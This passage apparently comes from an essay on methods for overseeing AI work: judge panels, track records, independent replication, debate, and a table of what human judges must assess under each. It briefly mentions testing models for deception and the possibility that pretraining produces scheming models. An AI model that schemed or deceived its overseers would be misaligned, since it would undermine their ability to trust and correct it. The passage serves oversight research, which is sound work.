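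Using a mix of models as judges helped more when the judges could talk. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but lowered it slightly, from 51% to 48%, in panels of seven copies of one model. Panels of seven did no better overall than panels of three, so a developer should worry more about which models are on a panel than about how large it is.

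### Track records and replication

People often trust a doctor or an engineer because of past results, and an AI can build a record too, for instance through forecasting scores. The record is good evidence if the next task resembles the earlier ones. Even then, ruling out rare errors takes many cases. If an adviser has made no serious error in 300 independent cases, then at 95% confidence the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such cases. A new model may also behave differently from its predecessor, so developers cannot assume the old record applies to it.

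For research judgment, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a model on projects that finished after its training data ends. Researchers could give an AI the early notes and code, have it continue the work, and compare its choices with what happened. This would build a record of its judgment faster than waiting for new projects. The record would still leave out the case that matters most for safety, an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because nobody can allow repeated catastrophes to measure how often they occur.

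Independent replication protects against luck, fraud and careless work, but less well against a shared assumption. In the case of the signalling chemicals, any number of laboratories could repeat the 1-millisecond measurement, get the same answer and all misinterpret it. Using a different method would be more informative. In alignment research, too, a second team should ideally use different models and a different test for deception, since AI analysts built on the same model share tendencies even when their results vary. Some replications could also be very expensive. Carlsmith notes that if ordinary pretraining turned out to produce scheming models, researchers might have to repeat that stage of training many times in different ways.

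### What each method needs from the human judge

All these methods reduce the amount of work that people have to evaluate, but each leaves them with a different question to answer.

| Method | What a person must judge | Where this is easiest |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Which side is right about the last, narrowest claim | Disputes that come down to a fact someone can look up |
| Training on checkable tasks | Whether the practice tasks are close enough to the real one | Real tasks that people can sometimes check afterwards |
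| Rubric | Which features make the work good | Routine work with many agreed examples |
| Track record | Whether the new case resembles the old ones | Frequent decisions with quick results |
| Independent replication | Whether the teams could share a mistake | Quantities that people can measure in several ways |

Debate requires the smallest judgments, provided the argument breaks into small claims. Relying on training on checkable tasks, or on a track record, requires judging whether the earlier tasks resemble the new one, and relying on replication requires judging whether the replications are independent. These judgments can be much easier than judging the work itself. A foundation that cannot assess a vaccine's design may be able to tell that two laboratories used different methods. The advantage is smaller for a safety assessment, because one of the hardest questions is whether tests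 on today's AI resemble the conditions a far more powerful system will face.

Combining methods helps if they fail in different cases, as independent proof checkers do. If debate and replication both depend on the same mistaken theory, using both may catch few errors that one alone would miss.

People can partly test a method such as debate before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts questions that experts can already answer, and testing whether debate or another method leads the non-experts to the experts' conclusions. Carlsmith would have AI researchers run many experiments of this kind. The results would show how well a method helps a novice judge an expert's work. Someone would then have to decide whether the method would also help an expert judge an AI that is better than any expert.
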